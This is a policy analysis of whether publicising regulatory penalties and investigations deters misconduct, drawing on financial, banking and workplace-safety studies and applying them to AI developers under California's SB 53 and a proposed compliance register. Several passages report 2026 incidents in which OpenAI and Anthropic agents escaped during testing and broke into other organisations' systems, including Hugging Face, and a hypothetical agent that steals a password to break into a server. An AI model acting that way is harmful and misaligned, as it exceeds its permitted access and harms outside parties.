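A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule if complying costs less than it expects to lose by breaking it. Call the cost of compliance C, the chance that officials catch and name the company p, the fine F, and the loss from publicity R. That loss might include departing customers, a lower share price or higher wages for staff who now think less of their employer. The company complies if

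C < p(F + R)

Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping some safety tests. It thinks there is an even chance that officials would catch and name it, and the fine is $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. The expected fine is only $500,000. Complying saves the developer money only if the fine and the publicity together would cost more than $40 million ($20 million divided by one half), so the publicity alone must cost more than $39 million. That threshold rises to $199 million if the chance of getting caught is one in ten, and it is still $19 million if getting caught is certain.

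Real managers also comply because they think they should, and they have to guess at p, F and R. A published penalty can change other firms' guesses by showing that officials do catch violators and what happens to a company afterward. Publicity could also backfire. If other firms read that a competitor saved $20 million by breaking a rule, paid $1 million and lost no customers, they may conclude that breaking the rule costs less than following it.

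### What British investors punished

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, estimated R for British companies. They chose a period when British financial regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished a case, so investors tended to learn about the misconduct and the fine on the same day. Private lawsuits rarely followed.

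The regulators made 341 enforcement announcements between 2001 and January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. The researchers studied 40 of these, after dropping cases in which the news had leaked, the regulator had not specified the compensation, or other events could have moved the share price. Over the three days around the announcement, these companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68 percent more than the wider market's movement would predict. Fines and compensation came to about 0.26 percent of a company's value, so the researchers attributed the rest, about 1.4 percent, to lost reputation.

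They describe this loss as nearly nine times the fines, but that figure excludes the compensation that some companies also had to pay. The loss was a little over five times the fines and compensation combined, which is still much heavier than the official penalty.

The average combines two sharply different groups of cases. In 26, the misconduct hurt the company's own customers or investors, for example through misleading advertisements. In the other 14, it hurt third parties who did no business with the company, such as through weak controls against money laundering or trades intended to move a market price.

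| Who was harmed | Cases | Average fine | Average compensation | Change in value blamed on reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | 0.13% of company value | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | 0.19% | None | +0.43%, not statistically significant |

Fines for harming third parties were larger on average, so small fines can't explain why investors ignored that harm. A more likely explanation is that a customer who was sold a bad pension has a reason to leave, while a bank's ordinary customers lose nothing when it fails to notice a money launderer.

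Fourteen cases are too few to show that harming third parties never lowers a company's market value. For a company worth $100 billion, the $39 million in the example above is about 0.04 percent of its value, which is too small a fall for a study of this size to detect. But a company that large might also save far more than $20 million by breaking the rules, and Armour and colleagues found that bigger companies lost a smaller share of their value. They studied only companies that regulators had penalized, so they could not tell whether competitors behaved better afterward.

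In a column for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because the market won't penalize the firms. SB 53 deals mostly with harm to third parties, and its maximum penalty is small.

### When American bank orders became public

Until 1989, American bank regulators generally kept their formal orders against troubled banks secret. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed in 1985 to publish its orders, only 57 of the 768 letters it received supported the idea, according to *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019). Banks opposed the proposal, saying they feared runs. Congress required publication in 1989, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations.

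To compare public orders with secret ones, the researchers first had to identify the secret ones. Some were still in force in 1989, and regulators published a notice when they later ended each of these, giving the bank's name and the order's original date. The researchers used these notices to identify the orders and added some older ones from the National Archives.

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that publication led the regulators to issue more orders, act sooner and rely more on signs of trouble that outsiders could also see. Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, summarized the numbers in a 2020 draft. Compared with the years of secrecy, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue an order in counties with more newspapers per person, and they acted 31 percent faster there. The orders also became 46 percent longer, contained more boilerplate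 and required another five and a half years of education to understand. The regulators seem to have been protecting their own reputations.

Deposits above the insured limit also fell at banks with public orders, especially when newspapers covered the order. Those depositors stood to lose money if the bank failed, much like the customers in the British cases. Banks with public orders raised their capital ratios slightly, yet they were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks with secret orders, and they failed nearly nine months sooner. Some may have been beyond saving, in which case failing early could have limited the damage, but others might have survived if their depositors had not heard about the orders.

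The savings and loan crisis could also explain many of these changes. The researchers tested for it and got similar results, but because the law applied to the whole country at once, they couldn't compare these banks with others whose orders stayed secret.

If AI regulators reacted in the same way, publication would raise p, because officials who know the public is watching would bring more cases. They might also focus on breaches the public can see, such as a missing safety framework, and neglect less visible ones, such as skipped tests.

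### Estimating how many offenders escape

A regulator that publishes fewer penalties than last year may have deterred misconduct, or it may have stopped looking for it. Ashton, Burnett and colleagues (2021), in *Known unknowns*, tried to tell these apart in British finance with a method ecologists use to count animals. If a biologist marks 100 fish from a pond, puts them back, and later finds 10 marked fish in a second catch of 100, the pond probably holds about 1,000. The researchers treat a penalty as the mark and look at how often regulators catch the same firms again.

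The researchers collected 1,869 notices that regulators issued between 2002 and 2015. After exclusions, these covered 1,389 firms, nearly 100 of which had offended in more than one year. The share of regulated firms that regulators caught fell after 2010, but the estimated chance of catching an offender in a given year rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent. Both percentages are upper limits, because firms that regulators have never caught are presumably better at hiding.

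A drop in the number of firms caught suggests deterrence if officials are also catching a larger share of offenders. For example, if officials catch 10 percent of offenders and find 20 firms, there are about 200 offenders. If they later catch 25 percent and find 15 firms, there are only about 60.

The estimates are shaky, though, because they depend heavily on the small group of repeat offenders. The 25 percent could plausibly be anything from 16 to 38 percent, and a simpler version of the model gives 3.6 percent before 2010 and 7.5 percent afterward. Regulators may also have begun to watch known offenders more closely after 2010. If so, they would have caught more of them without getting better at finding new ones, and the argument for deterrence would be much weaker.

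Even if misconduct did fall, Ashton and colleagues could not say why, because fines grew, the government reorganized the regulators, and newspapers covered bank misconduct more at around the same time. The number of cases with fines in the previous year had no significant link to how many offenders regulators caught, so the study offers little evidence that publicity in particular deters misconduct.

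It is more useful as a guide to p, the chance of being caught. British financial firms need permission to trade and must report to their regulator, but the regulator seems to have caught no more than about a quarter of offenders. California's attorney general has fewer ways to monitor an AI developer, so the 50% chance in the example was too high. At 25%, the loss from publicity would have to exceed $79 million.

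### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best evidence that publicity deters other firms comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. In 2009 it adopted a national rule to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The release named the company and described what inspectors had found.

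Johnson (2020) used this cut-off as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was much more likely to publicize the larger penalty. If workplaces near the first factory later become safer than workplaces near the second, the publicity is the likely reason. OSHA never announced the cut-off, so companies had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below it.

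Johnson looked at inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at these neighbors when the original penalty was just above the cut-off than when it was just below. OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is 73 percent below the 2.3 that inspectors would normally have found.

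An inspection, by comparison, typically reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The estimated effect of reading about a neighbor's penalty is larger, at 73 percent, but it is imprecise, and the uncertainty Johnson reports is consistent with a fall of only about a fifth. Some fall is still very likely.

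The most quoted result, from Johnson (2022), is that one OSHA press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. The effect was weaker farther away but covered many more workplaces. Across all workplaces in the sector within 50 kilometers, violations fell by about 30 percent, which is 75 percent of the improvement expected if OSHA had inspected each one. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a more conservative figure of at least 40 inspections. Either number would make a press release an efficient tool for an agency that can visit less than one percent of workplaces a year.

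Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the 2009 policy, told the trade magazine Safety+Health that one large penalty might have a short-term effect but probably not a long-term one. Johnson's estimates do not support his doubt about the long term, because violations were still lower two to three years after the penalty, although the figures for each period are noisy. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small penalty gets no press release, which is a fair criticism of any rule that publicizes cases by penalty size.

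#### Why the neighbors improved

The effect depended on how well workers were organized. Johnson compared counties and found that a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection where unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. States showed the same pattern, with no improvement in "right-to-work" states, where unions cannot make all the workers they represent pay fees.

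Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, so employers fix hazards before they make the news. Violations of other rules fell by as much as violations of the rules that the publicized workplace had broken, which suggests that managers weren't just using the press releases to learn which rules OSHA cared about. Counties with strong unions surely differ from the rest in other ways, so the evidence about unions is weaker than the evidence that press releases deter violations.

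Publicity also raises the chance of getting caught. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examines 554 OSHA press releases using the same cut-off. In the six months after a release, employees at nearby workplaces in the same industry sent the agency about 15 percent more tips, or roughly 400 extra tips across all the releases, but the effect then disappeared. It was concentrated in releases that included instructions for reporting a problem, and there was no significant increase when the news media did not cover the release.

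The extra tips led to more inspections, and the number of violations OSHA detected rose by about 21 percent. This is compatible with Johnson's result because Johnson measured violations per inspection over three years, whereas Heese and Leonelli counted all the violations OSHA found in a county during the first six months, when it was inspecting more often. A regulator that starts publishing penalties therefore shouldn't be alarmed if it detects more violations at first.

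### Who would make an AI developer pay?

Most victims of the catastrophes that SB 53 covers would never have done business with the developer. If American investors behave like the British ones, a penalty for skipping a biological-weapons test might hardly move a developer's share price. But American investors might react more strongly, because American shareholders and customers sue far more often and a published finding would help them sue.

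Staff are another possible source of pressure. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so they may have even more bargaining power than factory workers with a strong union. But the workers in Johnson's study were themselves in danger, whereas a skipped test endangers a developer's engineers no more than anyone else. Engineers who own shares in the company would also lose money if the publicity hurt it, so whether staff would use their power depends on how much they care about other people.

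The OSHA press releases that Johnson studied also reached managers who might otherwise have heard nothing about the agency. Frontier developers follow each other closely, so they would all hear of a penalty within hours, but they might learn little from it.

Nobody can test whether a penalty under SB 53 would deter other developers until California imposes one. There is some evidence of how outsiders responded to the incidents of 2026, especially the July break-in at Hugging Face.

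OpenAI's own customers had little direct reason to leave. According to Xinhua, the company said the attack did not affect their data or the availability of its products. Customers could still have concluded that a company that loses track of its agents might also be careless with their data, but there seem to be no public figures on whether any left.

Hugging Face, the victim, asked OpenAI for much more than any SB 53 fine. It wanted the full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, and by July 27 OpenAI had agreed to neither (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not suing. A $100 million payment would exceed the $39 million in the example, but a request alone costs OpenAI nothing. Hugging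 Face could also ask because it knew who had attacked it and what the attack had done. When a developer skips a test and no disaster follows, there is no victim to ask for compensation.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards. In August it said it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. California did not sue until November, so the threat of a penalty was at most one reason among several.

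#### The insurers' response

Insurers have reacted more visibly than customers. By August 2026 they were increasingly interested in excluding AI from their coverage, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Firms that insure against hacking were also changing their policies to deal with AI agents, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats this as a problem for the whole economy and proposes four government measures to build a better market.

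Anthropic already bears some of the cost. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the documents for the company's planned share sale disclose rising premiums for insurance that protects its directors and officers from lawsuits, uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover.

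These costs do not necessarily deter anyone from breaking safety rules. An insurer that excludes all AI treats careful and reckless developers alike, so neither gains by spending more on testing. In the formula, R has to be a cost that a company can avoid by complying. Copyright claims, which are unrelated to catastrophic risk, have also given insurers reasons to pull back from covering AI.

Exclusions could still help indirectly. If a hospital's insurance no longer covers damage by an AI agent, the hospital bears that risk itself. It then has a good reason to ask how the developer tests its agents, and it can take its business elsewhere. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging developers with bad records more, but only if they have records they can trust.

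If Anthropic's shares begin trading, researchers could apply the British method to any penalty it receives. They would have very few cases, and big AI companies make so many announcements that it would be hard to find three days around a penalty with no other company news.

California could apply the easiest lesson from OSHA when it announces its first SB 53 penalty, by explaining how employees at other developers can report a breach and how the law protects them. If more of them came forward and the chance of a violator getting caught rose from one in four to one in two, the publicity in the example would need to cost the firm $39 million, instead of $79 million, to deter it.

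## Should regulators name a company before they have reached a finding?

A regulator that publishes only penalties may leave the public uninformed for years while it investigates. In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating, then dropped most of the plan under pressure from the financial industry, the government and a House of Lords committee. The case for early naming is strongest for firms that operate without permission and for investigations that are already public.

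American and European officials are looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. News of these inquiries gives the public very little evidence about whether either company broke a rule.

### The FCA's plan and its retreat

Under a policy dating from 2001, the FCA announced an investigation only in "exceptional circumstances", typically once or twice a year. It did not normally confirm an investigation even after the firm had disclosed it.

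A pension scandal led to pressure to change this policy. Almost half the people who transferred out of the British Steel Pension Scheme did so after unsuitable advice, according to the FCA's *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024). The FCA opened multiple investigations in 2018 and said publicly that it had many under way, but it named none of the firms. Steelworkers kept calling to ask whether they could trust their advisers. In 2022 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee told the FCA to look into publishing lists of firms under investigation when it had significant grounds to believe they were doing serious harm.

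In its February 2024 consultation paper, *Our Enforcement Guide and publicising enforcement investigations*, the FCA proposed to announce an investigation and name the firm whenever this served the public interest. It would normally add that it had not yet decided whether the firm had broken any rules, and it would announce if it later closed the case without action. The FCA pointed out that Britain's competition, communications and energy regulators already took a similar approach.

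Most of the replies came from those the FCA might name or from their advisers. Firms, trade bodies and professional advisers sent 104 of the 133 responses, and consumer and non-profit groups sent 12, according to *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025), the FCA policy statement that ended the dispute. The overwhelming majority of respondents opposed naming more regulated firms. TheCityUK's *Our response to FCA CP24/2 ‘Our Enforcement Guide and publicising enforcement investigations’* called the plan disproportionate and warned that it could make Britain less attractive to business.

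In November 2024 the FCA admitted that its plan "came as a surprise" and softened it. It would now weigh the harm to the firm, give the firm ten business days to object instead of one day's notice, and name only firms whose investigations began after the change. It also argued that few firms would be affected. The FCA regulates about 42,000 firms and opens investigations into 10 to 12 of them a year. It had been announcing one or two of those investigations a year, and it expected the new public interest test to add perhaps one or two more. Firms had some reason not to rely on that forecast, because the test left so much to the FCA's judgment.

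The Lords committee concluded in February 2025 that the FCA had not made a convincing case for change, according to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025). Insurance Age's *Lords Committee ‘unconvinced’ on FCA name and shame proposal* reports that the committee called the consultation an "abject failure". The FCA gave up the public interest test the next month. CMS's *FCA confirms approach to publicising investigations and updates Enforcement Guide* attributes this "retreat" to scrutiny from the government as well as the industry.

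The FCA policy that took effect on June 3, 2025 keeps the exceptional-circumstances test for naming regulated firms but adds three narrower powers. The FCA may name a firm it suspects of operating without permission, or of a crime linked to unregulated business, if this would warn consumers or help the investigation. It may confirm an investigation that the firm or another public body has already disclosed. It may also describe an investigation without identifying the firm.

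### How often the FCA has used the new rules

*Enforcement Watch 1* (2026) reports that the FCA opened 23 enforcement operations in the first seven months, each of which can cover several firms or people. The FCA confirmed three investigations that listed companies had already announced (John Wood Group, Drax and WH Smith) and described two investigations into insurers without naming them. It named nobody in the two operations that concerned unauthorized business, citing operational reasons, although even the industry had broadly supported naming in such cases.

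The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) named one firm, The Claims Protection Agency (TCPA), under its old test of exceptional circumstances. TCPA looked for people who might be owed compensation over car loans and referred them to law firms. The FCA was investigating whether TCPA's advertising misled them. It first planned to announce the investigation without naming TCPA, then decided to name it and gave it 24 hours' notice, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). TCPA challenged the decision in the High Court and lost. The court accepted that the FCA had considered the harm to TCPA and found it reasonable for the regulator to put consumers first.

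The announcement appeared on January 2, 2026, four months after the FCA told TCPA of its plans. By then TCPA had agreed to stop taking new customers and to withdraw its advertisements, so the news was mainly useful to people who had already signed up.

The judgment also lends some support to the FCA's critics, who had argued that the existing test was broad enough. The FCA had said that the test required circumstances that were "particularly unusual or unprecedented". Misleading advertisements are not unprecedented, yet the FCA used that test to name TCPA, and the court agreed.

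### The argument for naming early

Supporters of early naming argue that investigations are slow and that customers keep dealing with a suspect firm in the meantime. If the regulator named the firm, customers could protect themselves, witnesses would learn that the regulator wanted their evidence, and other firms with the same problem could fix it before anyone was fined.

Investigations are slow. Those the FCA closed in 2023–24 took an average of 42 months. Fifteen of the 36 operations it closed in 2025–26 had lasted more than five years, according to FCA enforcement data. These figures partly reflect an effort to clear old cases, and newer ones may move faster. Between July 2024 and March 2026, ten operations reached a public outcome within 16 months.

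Customers may still have some protection while they wait. The FCA can restrict an authorised firm's business before an investigation ends, and it normally publishes the restriction. Every British Steel adviser under investigation already had substantial public restrictions when the FCA opened its case. Naming them as under investigation could have alerted former clients to possible bad advice, but it would have helped new clients less.

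The FCA has few such powers over unregulated firms, which account for more than 60 percent of its investigations into firms. Customers of these firms therefore have much more to gain from the FCA naming a firm before it reaches a finding.

Customers also have to know what to do with the information. Industry respondents warned that some would pay exit charges or lock in losses by leaving a firm that the regulator later cleared.

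The FCA gave no figures to show that announcements bring in witnesses. Heese and Leonelli found that American workplace-safety press releases prompted more tips, but those releases announced penalties, not open investigations. Whistleblower reports to the FCA rose by about a fifth in 2025–26, from 1,131 to 1,369, but the new policy probably did not cause the rise because the FCA rarely used it.

Naming a company early could plausibly lead other firms to correct themselves sooner. In May 2022 a mistaken trade at Citigroup disrupted several European stock markets. The FCA said nothing about its investigation until it fined the bank £27.8 million two years later. An earlier announcement could have prompted other banks to check their own trading controls.

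Other banks would have needed only a description of the problem for that, not Citigroup's name. The FCA now publishes some information of this kind. In July 2026 it reported 11 investigations under its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and listed the sectors involved, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Enforcement Watch 2* (2026).

Leaving out the name can also harm firms that are not under investigation. Three accounting firms had audited London Capital & Finance, the failed bond seller. The FCA investigated one of them, PwC, and eventually fined it £15 million for failing to report a suspected fraud. If the FCA had announced an investigation into an unnamed auditor, the other two would have fallen under suspicion.

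### How many cases end in nothing?

Critics of early naming argue that the market will punish named firms even though many will never face a finding, and that a regulator may be reluctant to drop a weak case once it is public.

When the FCA made its proposal, about 65 percent of its cases ended without action. That share has since fallen to 52 percent of the operations it closed in 2024–25 and 44 percent (16 of 36) in 2025–26. These figures include investigations into individuals and unregulated firms, so the rate for the regulated firms at issue could differ.

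Closing a case without action also doesn't clear the firm. The regulator may have found nothing wrong, or it may have lacked the evidence or staff to pursue a firm that broke the rules. The FCA deliberately cut its caseload from 220 open operations in April 2023 to 127 in March 2026. It closed 91 investigations without action between March 2023 and March 2025, according to FStech's *FCA ‘closes 100 investigations’ without taking further action*.

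The FCA expects fewer investigations to close without action in future because it now investigates more selectively. In June 2025 it said that none of the investigations into regulated firms it had opened since April 2023 had closed that way. This is limited evidence, because the oldest of those cases had been open for only 26 months. The strongest cases may well finish first, so weaker ones could still have been open.

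### Do investors punish a firm that is only under investigation?

Opponents of the plan gave the FCA three examples of falling share prices. Partnership Assurance lost 7 percent in 2013 after the media reported an investigation, Quindell lost 14 percent in 2015, and the parent of Countrywide Assured lost 5 percent in 2016.

The FCA replied with a wider set of cases. It had announced the Countrywide investigation on the same day as related ones into four other companies, and it later closed all five without action. It then looked at its 2024 enforcement outcomes against listed companies or their subsidiaries, including seven cases where the investigation had become public before it ended. The table shows how share prices moved on the day of the news.

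| Company whose shares traded | Change that day | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of Countrywide Assured | −5% | No action |
| Lloyds Banking Group | −0.94% | No action |
| Old Mutual | +0.21% | No action |
| Prudential | +0.83% | No action |
| Deutsche Bank | +3.16% | No action |
| Metro Bank | −6.05% | Enforcement |
| Link Administration Holdings | −5.27% | Enforcement |
| Banco Sabadell, owner of TSB | −0.58% | Enforcement |
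| Citigroup | −0.03% | Enforcement |
| Volkswagen | +0.89% | Enforcement |
| HSBC | +1.06% | Enforcement |
| Barclays | +8.72% | Enforcement |

The average change is small, at about −0.3 percent for the first five companies and −0.2 percent for the other seven. But the second average would be −1.7 percent without Barclays, whose shares rose by almost 9 percent, and an investigation is very unlikely to have caused that rise. Unlike Armour and colleagues in their study of final penalties, the FCA did not subtract the movement of the wider market, so ordinary market news could easily hide the effect it was looking for.

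The figures suggest that investors care more about the likely bill than about the investigation itself. Link's shares fell 5 percent when it disclosed the investigation in 2019, but 20 percent in 2022, when it announced that the FCA was seeking up to £306 million for investors. The large falls also came at relatively small companies. Investors learn little about the whole of Deutsche Bank from an investigation into one subsidiary, whereas an investigation into a small firm could threaten its survival.

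Most firms that the FCA regulates have no traded shares. They fear losing clients, lenders or staff, and neither side produced much evidence about those losses. The FCA also didn't report whether the five companies' shares moved when it closed their cases, which would have helped show whether a closing announcement repairs any damage.

Large listed companies may have to tell investors that they are under investigation, so the FCA's decision not to name them often makes little difference. In June 2025 the FCA had 40 open investigations into regulated or publicly traded firms, and 22 were already public, including 14 that the firms had disclosed themselves.

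### Would a regulator cling to a weak case?

A regulator that has named a firm may keep investigating or press for a token settlement because it is embarrassed to admit that it found nothing. This is plausible, since Kleymenova and Tomy found that American bank regulators changed their behavior once their orders became public, apparently to protect their own reputations.

On the other hand, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright suggested that announcements might encourage the FCA to advance or drop its investigations sooner, since outsiders could see how long each one was taking. The FCA did close the five cases it had announced in 2016, and it publicized the closures as widely as the openings. This shows that the FCA can drop a public case, but nobody knows how quickly it would have dropped the same cases in secret.

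The FCA has promised to report every year how many of its publicized investigations ended without action. With so few announcements, it could take many years to learn much from those reports.

The arguments for and against naming a firm are often strongest for different firms. Customers of an unauthorised firm have little other protection, and the firm has less claim to have its reputation protected. A large listed company can usually survive the news, which may come out anyway. The difficult case is an unlisted authorised firm such as TCPA, because its customers may have no other way to learn of the investigation and its business might not survive the publicity.

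### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ruberry calls the inquiry the first major US regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI agents.

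Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and details of privacy policies. It also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations later. These details came from an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry.

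The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did, which would be directly relevant to announced compliance. But officials send such demands to gather evidence before they decide whether to sue, so the demands do not show that any statement was false. In its complaint against OpenAI, California at least states what the company allegedly did wrong.

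The FTC is also investigating possible violations of consumer law, which is separate from whether a developer met its duties under SB 53. It could close the inquiry without finding deception even if a company had broken its own safety framework.

Politics may have influenced the timing. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and Curi describes the inquiry as one of several steps by the administration to show that it is being firm with AI companies. This is a reason not to judge the strength of the evidence by the announcement, though the inquiry may still have a sound basis.

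### Has the European Commission opened an investigation?

As of December 6, 2026, the European Commission had not announced a formal investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI, although news coverage in October could easily have given the impression that it had. Punto Informatico ran the headline *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI"). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating both companies.

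The Commission had sent the companies requests for information, seeking more detail about the summer's break-ins and whether they had affected any organizations based in the EU. In December a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

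If the Commission opens proceedings, that will show that officials consider the matter worth pursuing under the AI Act, not that either company broke the law. The outcome may depend more on whether the Act applies than on what happened, since both companies have admitted that their agents attacked other organizations. The agents escaped during testing, and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far.

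### What early naming can do in AI

Officials did OpenAI and Anthropic little extra harm by confirming an inquiry, because the companies had already disclosed the break-ins. The FCA has a similar power to confirm what a firm has already announced. Both companies are also large enough that publicity alone is unlikely to ruin them.

Naming an AI company early, however, protects the public less than naming an investment firm does. Savers can keep their money out of a firm they know is under investigation, but Hugging Face could not have avoided OpenAI's agents by declining to do business with OpenAI. The argument that naming a company helps bring witnesses forward is more promising, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. When an agency confirms an inquiry, employees learn which agency wants that evidence.

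Announcing an investigation would tell the public more when the company denies the allegation and no regulator has commented. After the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. An announcement would have settled that, but the risk of unfairness would also have been greatest here, because the rule was ambiguous and OpenAI might have done nothing wrong.

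The FCA's compromise of withholding the name would rarely work for frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If California announced that it was investigating an unnamed developer over missing risk tiers, anyone who followed the subject would know it meant OpenAI.

AI regulators could reduce the unfairness by explaining why they close a case. If the Commission decides that the AI Act does not cover the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic could truthfully say that it investigated and took no action. Customers might take that as evidence that the companies' testing was safe, even though the Commission had decided only that the testing was outside its powers.

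## What should a public register of AI compliance show?

A public register of AI compliance should have a separate entry for each safety duty, showing who checked it, on what evidence and for which version of the model. Many entries would read "not yet checked", at least at first. That would still help, because today a reader usually can't tell whether a developer has passed an examination or never had one. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would have produced much of the evidence for such a register but left most of it on the developers' own websites.

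### Checking one claim in December 2026

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, releases a model called Tern 2.0 on December 1, 2026. It announces, "Our new model was released in full compliance with our safety framework and was independently audited." Larkfield is large enough that every duty in California's SB 53 applies to it.

An outsider who wants to check this first needs the version of the framework that applied on December 1. Larkfield's website has one dated July 2026, but SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish changes, so a version adopted in late November might not appear until late December. The outsider should save a copy now and look again at the end of the month. The law does not require Larkfield to keep old versions online, so anyone who starts later may have to rely on web archives. Larkfield might also have two safety documents, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and "our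 safety framework" could mean either one.

The next step is to list the duties, which usually appear in sentences with "will" or "must" rather than "may" or "aims to". A real framework could contain dozens. The table compares five from Larkfield's framework with the safety report the company published alongside the model.

| What the framework promises | What the report on Tern 2.0 contains | What the outsider still needs |
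|---|---|---|
| Test each model for help with biological weapons before release, and hold it back above a stated score | A score below the limit | The test records |
| Give outside testers at least 15 working days with the model before release | The testers' name, but no dates | The dates on which they had access |
| Let only approved staff open the model's weights | Nothing | The access logs |
| Review every alert about the company's own AI agents within 24 hours | Nothing | The alert logs |
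| Assess the risk of losing control of the model "where appropriate" | Nothing | Whether Larkfield made an assessment, and what "appropriate" means |

The public record has nothing further on any of the five duties. The outsider could ask the testers how long they had, but the testers may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Larkfield's confidential filings with California's Office of Emergency Services might mention the alerts, but the outsider cannot see them.

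The evidence for the audit claim is also weak. Larkfield links to a one-page letter in which an audit firm writes that it reviewed "Larkfield's safety practices" in September. Tern 2.0 was not yet final then, so the firm may have examined an older model or only the company's procedures. The outsider can ask for the full report, but no American law on frontier AI yet requires anyone to publish it.

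Claims like this will soon be more common. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A developer can meet that deadline before its auditor has found anything.

Finally, the outsider searches for official findings in the California attorney general's announcements, court records and the European Commission's press releases, and finds nothing about Larkfield, possibly because officials never looked. If Larkfield had also claimed to follow the federal government's voluntary framework for frontier models, the outsider might have had no text to check that claim against. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but declined to make it public.

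After all this work, the outsider knows only that Larkfield has a framework, that it reports one acceptable test score, and that an audit firm reviewed something in September, though the announcement might be entirely true. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups complained in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026) that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into whether AI companies follow "even their own commitments".

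### One entry for each duty

To fill these gaps, each register entry would need to give the developer, the model and its version, the duty, the status, who determined it, the evidence, the date, the expiry and any dispute. The duty should appear in its exact words, with the version of the framework or law it comes from. The evidence matters because an auditor who reads three months of access logs learns much more than one who interviews a manager.

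The register should list every duty as "not yet checked" on the day a model is released, without anyone having to apply. Otherwise it would contain only the duties that companies wanted checked.

Suppose the register opens in early 2027 and an auditor spends part of February at Larkfield. On March 1, the register's entries for Tern 2.0 under the July 2026 framework might look like this.

| Duty | Status | Who determined it, and on what evidence | Date | Expiry | Dispute |
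|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons test | Met | Auditor, from the original records and a repeat of the test | February 12 | When Larkfield changes the model or its safeguards | None |
| 15 working days for outside testers | Not met | Auditor, from logs that show 11 days | February 12 | None, because the release is over | Larkfield has appealed |
| Only approved staff open the weights | Met | Auditor, from three months of access logs | February 12 | August 12, or after any theft of passwords | None |
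| Alerts reviewed within 24 hours | Not yet checked | Nobody; Larkfield says it complies | – | – | None |
| Loss-of-control assessment "where appropriate" | Too vague to check | Register staff, from the framework's wording | February 19 | When Larkfield or a regulator defines "appropriate" | None |

Larkfield's claim of "full compliance" covers five promises. An auditor confirmed that Larkfield kept two of them and found that it broke a third. Nobody has examined the fourth, and there is no way to check the fifth.

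Three events then change the entries. On April 5, Larkfield releases Tern 2.1. On May 20, it discloses that an AI agent running on Tern 2.1 stole an employee's password and broke into another company's server, and that Larkfield took three days to notice. The outside testers had also spent four days with a nearly finished version of Tern 2.0, and on July 8 an appeals panel rules that those days count under the framework.

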